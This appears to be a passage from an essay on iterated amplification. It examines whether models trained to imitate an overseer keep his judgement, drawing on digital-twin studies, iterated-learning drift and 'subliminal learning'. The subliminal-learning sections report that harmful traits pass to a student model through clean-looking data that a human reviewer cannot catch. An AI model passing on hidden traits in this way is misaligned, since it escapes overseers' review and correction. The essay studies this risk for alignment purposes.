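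Somebody has to interpret what H writes. Suppose H writes "Give extra weight to people who have no other way to travel", meaning the extra 50 per cent that makes the suburban design win. A model could take "extra weight" to mean 20 per cent, which also fits the sentence. It would then choose the city-centre design, because the suburb's total of 120,000 minutes would count as 144,000, against 160,000 for the city centre.

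H could write the number into the rule, but he would have to foresee every trade-off that needs one. He could also check how the model applies his principles and add a rule whenever he disagreed with a decision. Reviewing 1,000 decisions at five minutes each would take about 83 hours. This is probably the least time-consuming way for one person to anchor a large system, but where the rules don't settle a case, the model still has to predict what H would say, just as H′ does.

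### Models that answer as a particular person

Researchers have tested how well language models make such guesses by building "digital twins", models that answer questions as a named individual would. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) collected two-hour interviews and survey answers from 1,052 American adults. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5, a recent Anthropic model, reads one person's interview and survey answers, then answers other questions as that person. On questions from the General Social Survey, which covers subjects like politics, religion and family, its answers matched the person's own 72.8 per cent of the time. Participants who retook the survey two weeks later repeated their first answers 79.5 per cent of the time.

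Dividing the first figure by the second gives 92 per cent. An earlier version of the study reported 85 per cent, and *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this was also a ratio to people's own consistency, not the share of answers that matched. The ratio makes the twins look better than they are, because someone who knew nothing about a participant would be right 59.3 per cent of the time by always choosing the most common answer. The twins closed about two thirds of the gap between that and the retest figure.

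A model can match a person's answers more often than the person repeats them. Suppose H answers yes to a question nine times out of ten. His answers on two occasions will agree 82 per cent of the time, but a model that always gave his usual answer would match him 90 per cent of the time. In principle, H′ could therefore be a steadier source of H's judgement than H himself, because it learns from his answers on many different days.

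The twins did worse at predicting choices with real money at stake. In five economic games, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger, their average error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and the participants' own retest gave 0.21. The twins' choices were too close to the ones that would earn the most money. H's work involves many trade-offs, so a model that reproduces his stated opinions may still weigh them differently than he would.

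In a larger test, reported in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built digital twins of people from their answers to more than 500 questions. They then gave the people and their twins 164 measures from entirely new studies. They scored accuracy by how far each twin's answer was from the person's, as a share of the response scale.

| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
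|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| The model with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| The model with demographic facts only | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| The full twin | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The 500 answers helped the model tell people apart but barely brought its guesses closer to what they said. For example, if two people with the same background rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4, a model that knows only their background may guess 3 for both. A twin that guesses 3 and 5 puts them in the right order, but each guess is still one point off.

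Peng and colleagues also found that the twins' answers were closer to those of the same model without any personal information than to those of the people they represented. Park and colleagues found the reverse. Their twins' answers matched the person's 73 per cent of the time and the generic model's 64 per cent of the time. Some of the difference may come from the newer model, although Peng and colleagues tried several others, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, without much better results. The questions probably matter more. Park and colleagues predicted survey attitudes partly from other survey attitudes, while many of Peng and colleagues' questions were unlike anything in the twins' data. H′ would often face unfamiliar questions too, because every new project raises some that H has never answered.

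H′ would have a large advantage over all these twins because it would learn from thousands of H's decisions on the same kind of work. A version of Park and colleagues' twins suggests that this would help somewhat. A smaller model reached 75.2 per cent after training on other participants' answers to the test questions. But in these tests the twins choose among fixed options or give a number on a scale, while H also has to think of the subquestions, so a twin could answer every question about wheelchairs as H would and still fail to ask one that H would have asked.

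A model can also imitate people in general without imitating anyone in particular. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) examined the same twins in 12 classic experiments. In one, people's choices depended on how the options were described, and the twins showed a similar effect. But the correlation between how far individual people departed from the average and how far their twins did was 0.003, and the median across all the experiments was 0.028. These figures would be low even for a good twin, because a single answer to an odd question contains a lot of chance variation that no model could predict. They still show that a model can behave like a typical person without having learned much about the individual it is meant to imitate.

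This is a particular problem if developers choose H because he is unusually prudent and wise, as Christiano hoped he would be. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) had models read people's social media posts and fill in a personality questionnaire as those people. The models did best on people near the middle of each scale. They often gave answers close to the middle for people at the extremes, and more posts did not reliably help. Most of these models are now old, but Peng and colleagues' twins also varied less than the people did on 154 of the 164 measures. If H is exceptionally careful about risk, H′ may be only as careful as most people are.

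### Learning someone's habits of expression

A model can also learn too much about the people who supply its data. Geva and colleagues examined datasets in which contributors wrote questions or sentences to train models. A language model of the time could often identify an example's author from the text alone, especially if that person had written many examples. It also did better on the task itself when it was given the author's identity.

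On one dataset, the model's accuracy fell by up to 23 percentage points on questions from people whose work it had not seen. When Geva and colleagues added some of an author's questions to the training data, accuracy on the rest rose by 10 to 20 points, so the new questions weren't simply harder. The largest dataset, with 380 contributors, showed little of this effect.

With only one H, X could learn his turns of phrase instead of his reasons. Suppose H tends to write "Could there be a problem with …" when he already suspects one. X may learn to report problems whenever those words appear. It would then score very well on H's own questions, and nobody would notice the error until the mayor used the same words without suspecting anything. This matters less inside the tree, where H or H′ writes every subquestion in the same style. But the top question and outside documents are written in other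 styles, so developers would need other people to write test questions even if H supplied every answer.

### A chain of learners

Iterated amplification repeatedly trains models on the output of models, so small differences between H and his imitators could build up. The cognitive scientists Griffiths and Kalish (2007) studied a simple version of this problem in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*. Each learner in a chain sees examples from the previous learner, infers what rule produced them, and produces examples for the next learner. The learners are Bayesian, meaning they begin with a prior probability for each possible rule and update it correctly on what they see.

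If every learner has the same prior and picks a rule in proportion to its updated probability, the chain drifts to the prior, whatever the first teacher believed. Let P(i) be the prior probability of rule i, and let d be the examples a learner sees. If the current learner's rule follows the prior, then the chance that the next learner picks rule j is

Σᵢ P(i) Σ_d P(d | i) P(j | d) = Σ_d P(d) P(j | d) = P(j).

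If any rule could lead to any other, the chain always reaches the prior eventually, and it stays there once it does.

Suppose H gives extra weight to the neglected suburb, but the learners start out 80 per cent confident that people count every minute equally. Each example has a 90 per cent chance of fitting the teacher's view. The table shows the chance that a learner further down the chain still holds H's view.

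| Learner in the chain | One example each | Five examples each |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 63% | 97% |
| 5th | 23% | 85% |
| 10th | 20% | 73% |
| 100th | 20% | 21% |

More examples slow the drift but don't change where it ends. Learners who always pick the most probable rule, instead of choosing each rule in proportion to its probability, can end up somewhere else, and in some cases they exaggerate the preferences in the prior.

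Amplification differs from this chain because H takes part in every round. If each learner in the first column were equally likely to get its example from H or from the learner before it, the chance of holding H's view would settle at about 49 per cent instead of 20. This is another reason H can't leave early. An H′ that stopped learning would at least stay the same, but if developers trained each new H′ on the last one's answers, they would again have a chain without H.

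Real neural networks also favour some patterns over others, though they are not ideal Bayesian learners. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* finds that, in chains of simple networks, regular structure survives from one network to the next on far fewer examples than the rest of the data needs. By analogy, a general rule like "prefer the cheaper design" might last through many rounds of training while H's exceptions to it disappear, and those exceptions may be where his judgement was most valuable.

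### Traits that pass between models

H could notice this kind of drift if he read enough of the answers. Some traits may pass from one model to another without leaving anything for him to notice. Cloud, Le and colleagues call this effect subliminal learning in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), having first announced it in 2025. They told a model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and trained a second copy of the original model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the second model named the owl more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent.

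More worrying traits passed on in the same way. Cloud and colleagues took a teacher model that often gave harmful answers, had it solve school mathematics problems, and kept only correct solutions with no sign of bad intent. A student trained on these solutions gave harmful answers to about 8 per cent of unrelated questions, compared with less than 1 per cent for models that learned from harmless teachers.

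The effect appeared only when teacher and student started from the same model or from very similar ones. To see why, suppose both start with the same parameters, and training changes the teacher's by a small amount Δ. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J describes how the outputs respond to the parameters. A small training step towards matching the teacher's outputs moves the student's parameters in the direction JᵀJΔ. The inner product of that direction with Δ is ‖JΔ‖², which can't be negative, so the student moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the outputs are about.

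In amplification, H′ and X could easily start from the same model, and X trains on what H′ and earlier versions of X write. If H′ had picked up an unwanted trait, X might inherit it even from correct answers on an unrelated topic, such as bus timetables, and H could approve every answer without preventing this. H's own traits can't pass to X this way because he and X have no common starting point, so he can influence X only through the content of his answers.

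It is unclear how serious this is in practice. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect in open-weight models depended on LoRA, a method that saves computation by training a small add-on to the model. The effect disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the instructions at the start of a conversation. One student model mentioned wolves in about half of its answers when those instructions were the same as in training, but in only 13 per cent when there were none, compared with 9 per cent before training. Nief and colleagues couldn't check OpenAI's models, where the effect is most reliable, because OpenAI doesn't publish how its training service works.

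Other findings suggest that the risk could be wider. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites recent work in which traits passed between different models when the training questions covered a broad range of subjects, as they would in amplification. However, Nature Asia reports that Cloud and colleagues consider the traits they chose, such as favourite animals, simplistic. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes that the research covers a single round of training, and that more work is needed to find out whether traits last through several rounds. Developers could reduce the risk by starting H′ and X from different models, though H′ would still bring its own assumptions.

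### Whether the system reflects H or his imitator

The twin studies suggest a way to find out whose judgement X has learned. Developers could put new questions to H, to the finished X, and to the model that X started from, which had learned nothing about H. The useful questions are those on which H and the original model differ, because when they agree, developers can't tell from X's answer which of them it follows.

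Suppose H and the original model agree on 600 questions out of 1,000, and X matches H on 850. If X matches H on all 600 of the shared answers, it matches him on only 250 of the other 400, which are the questions where using H as the anchor makes a difference. X then departs from H on more than a third of those questions, even though it matches him on 85% overall. To judge how bad that is, the developers would also need H to answer the 400 questions again a few weeks later, to see how often his own answers change.

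Some of the departures would be improvements. If X has learned how long tram tracks last, the city is better off with its answer than with H's. The weight for the suburb is different, because X would have replaced H's value judgement with one that nobody chose. That judgement would come from the text the original model learned from, written by millions of people, and from whatever its developers taught it afterwards. A system with one official anchor may therefore contain many other people's judgements, without anyone having decided whose to include or how much to count them.
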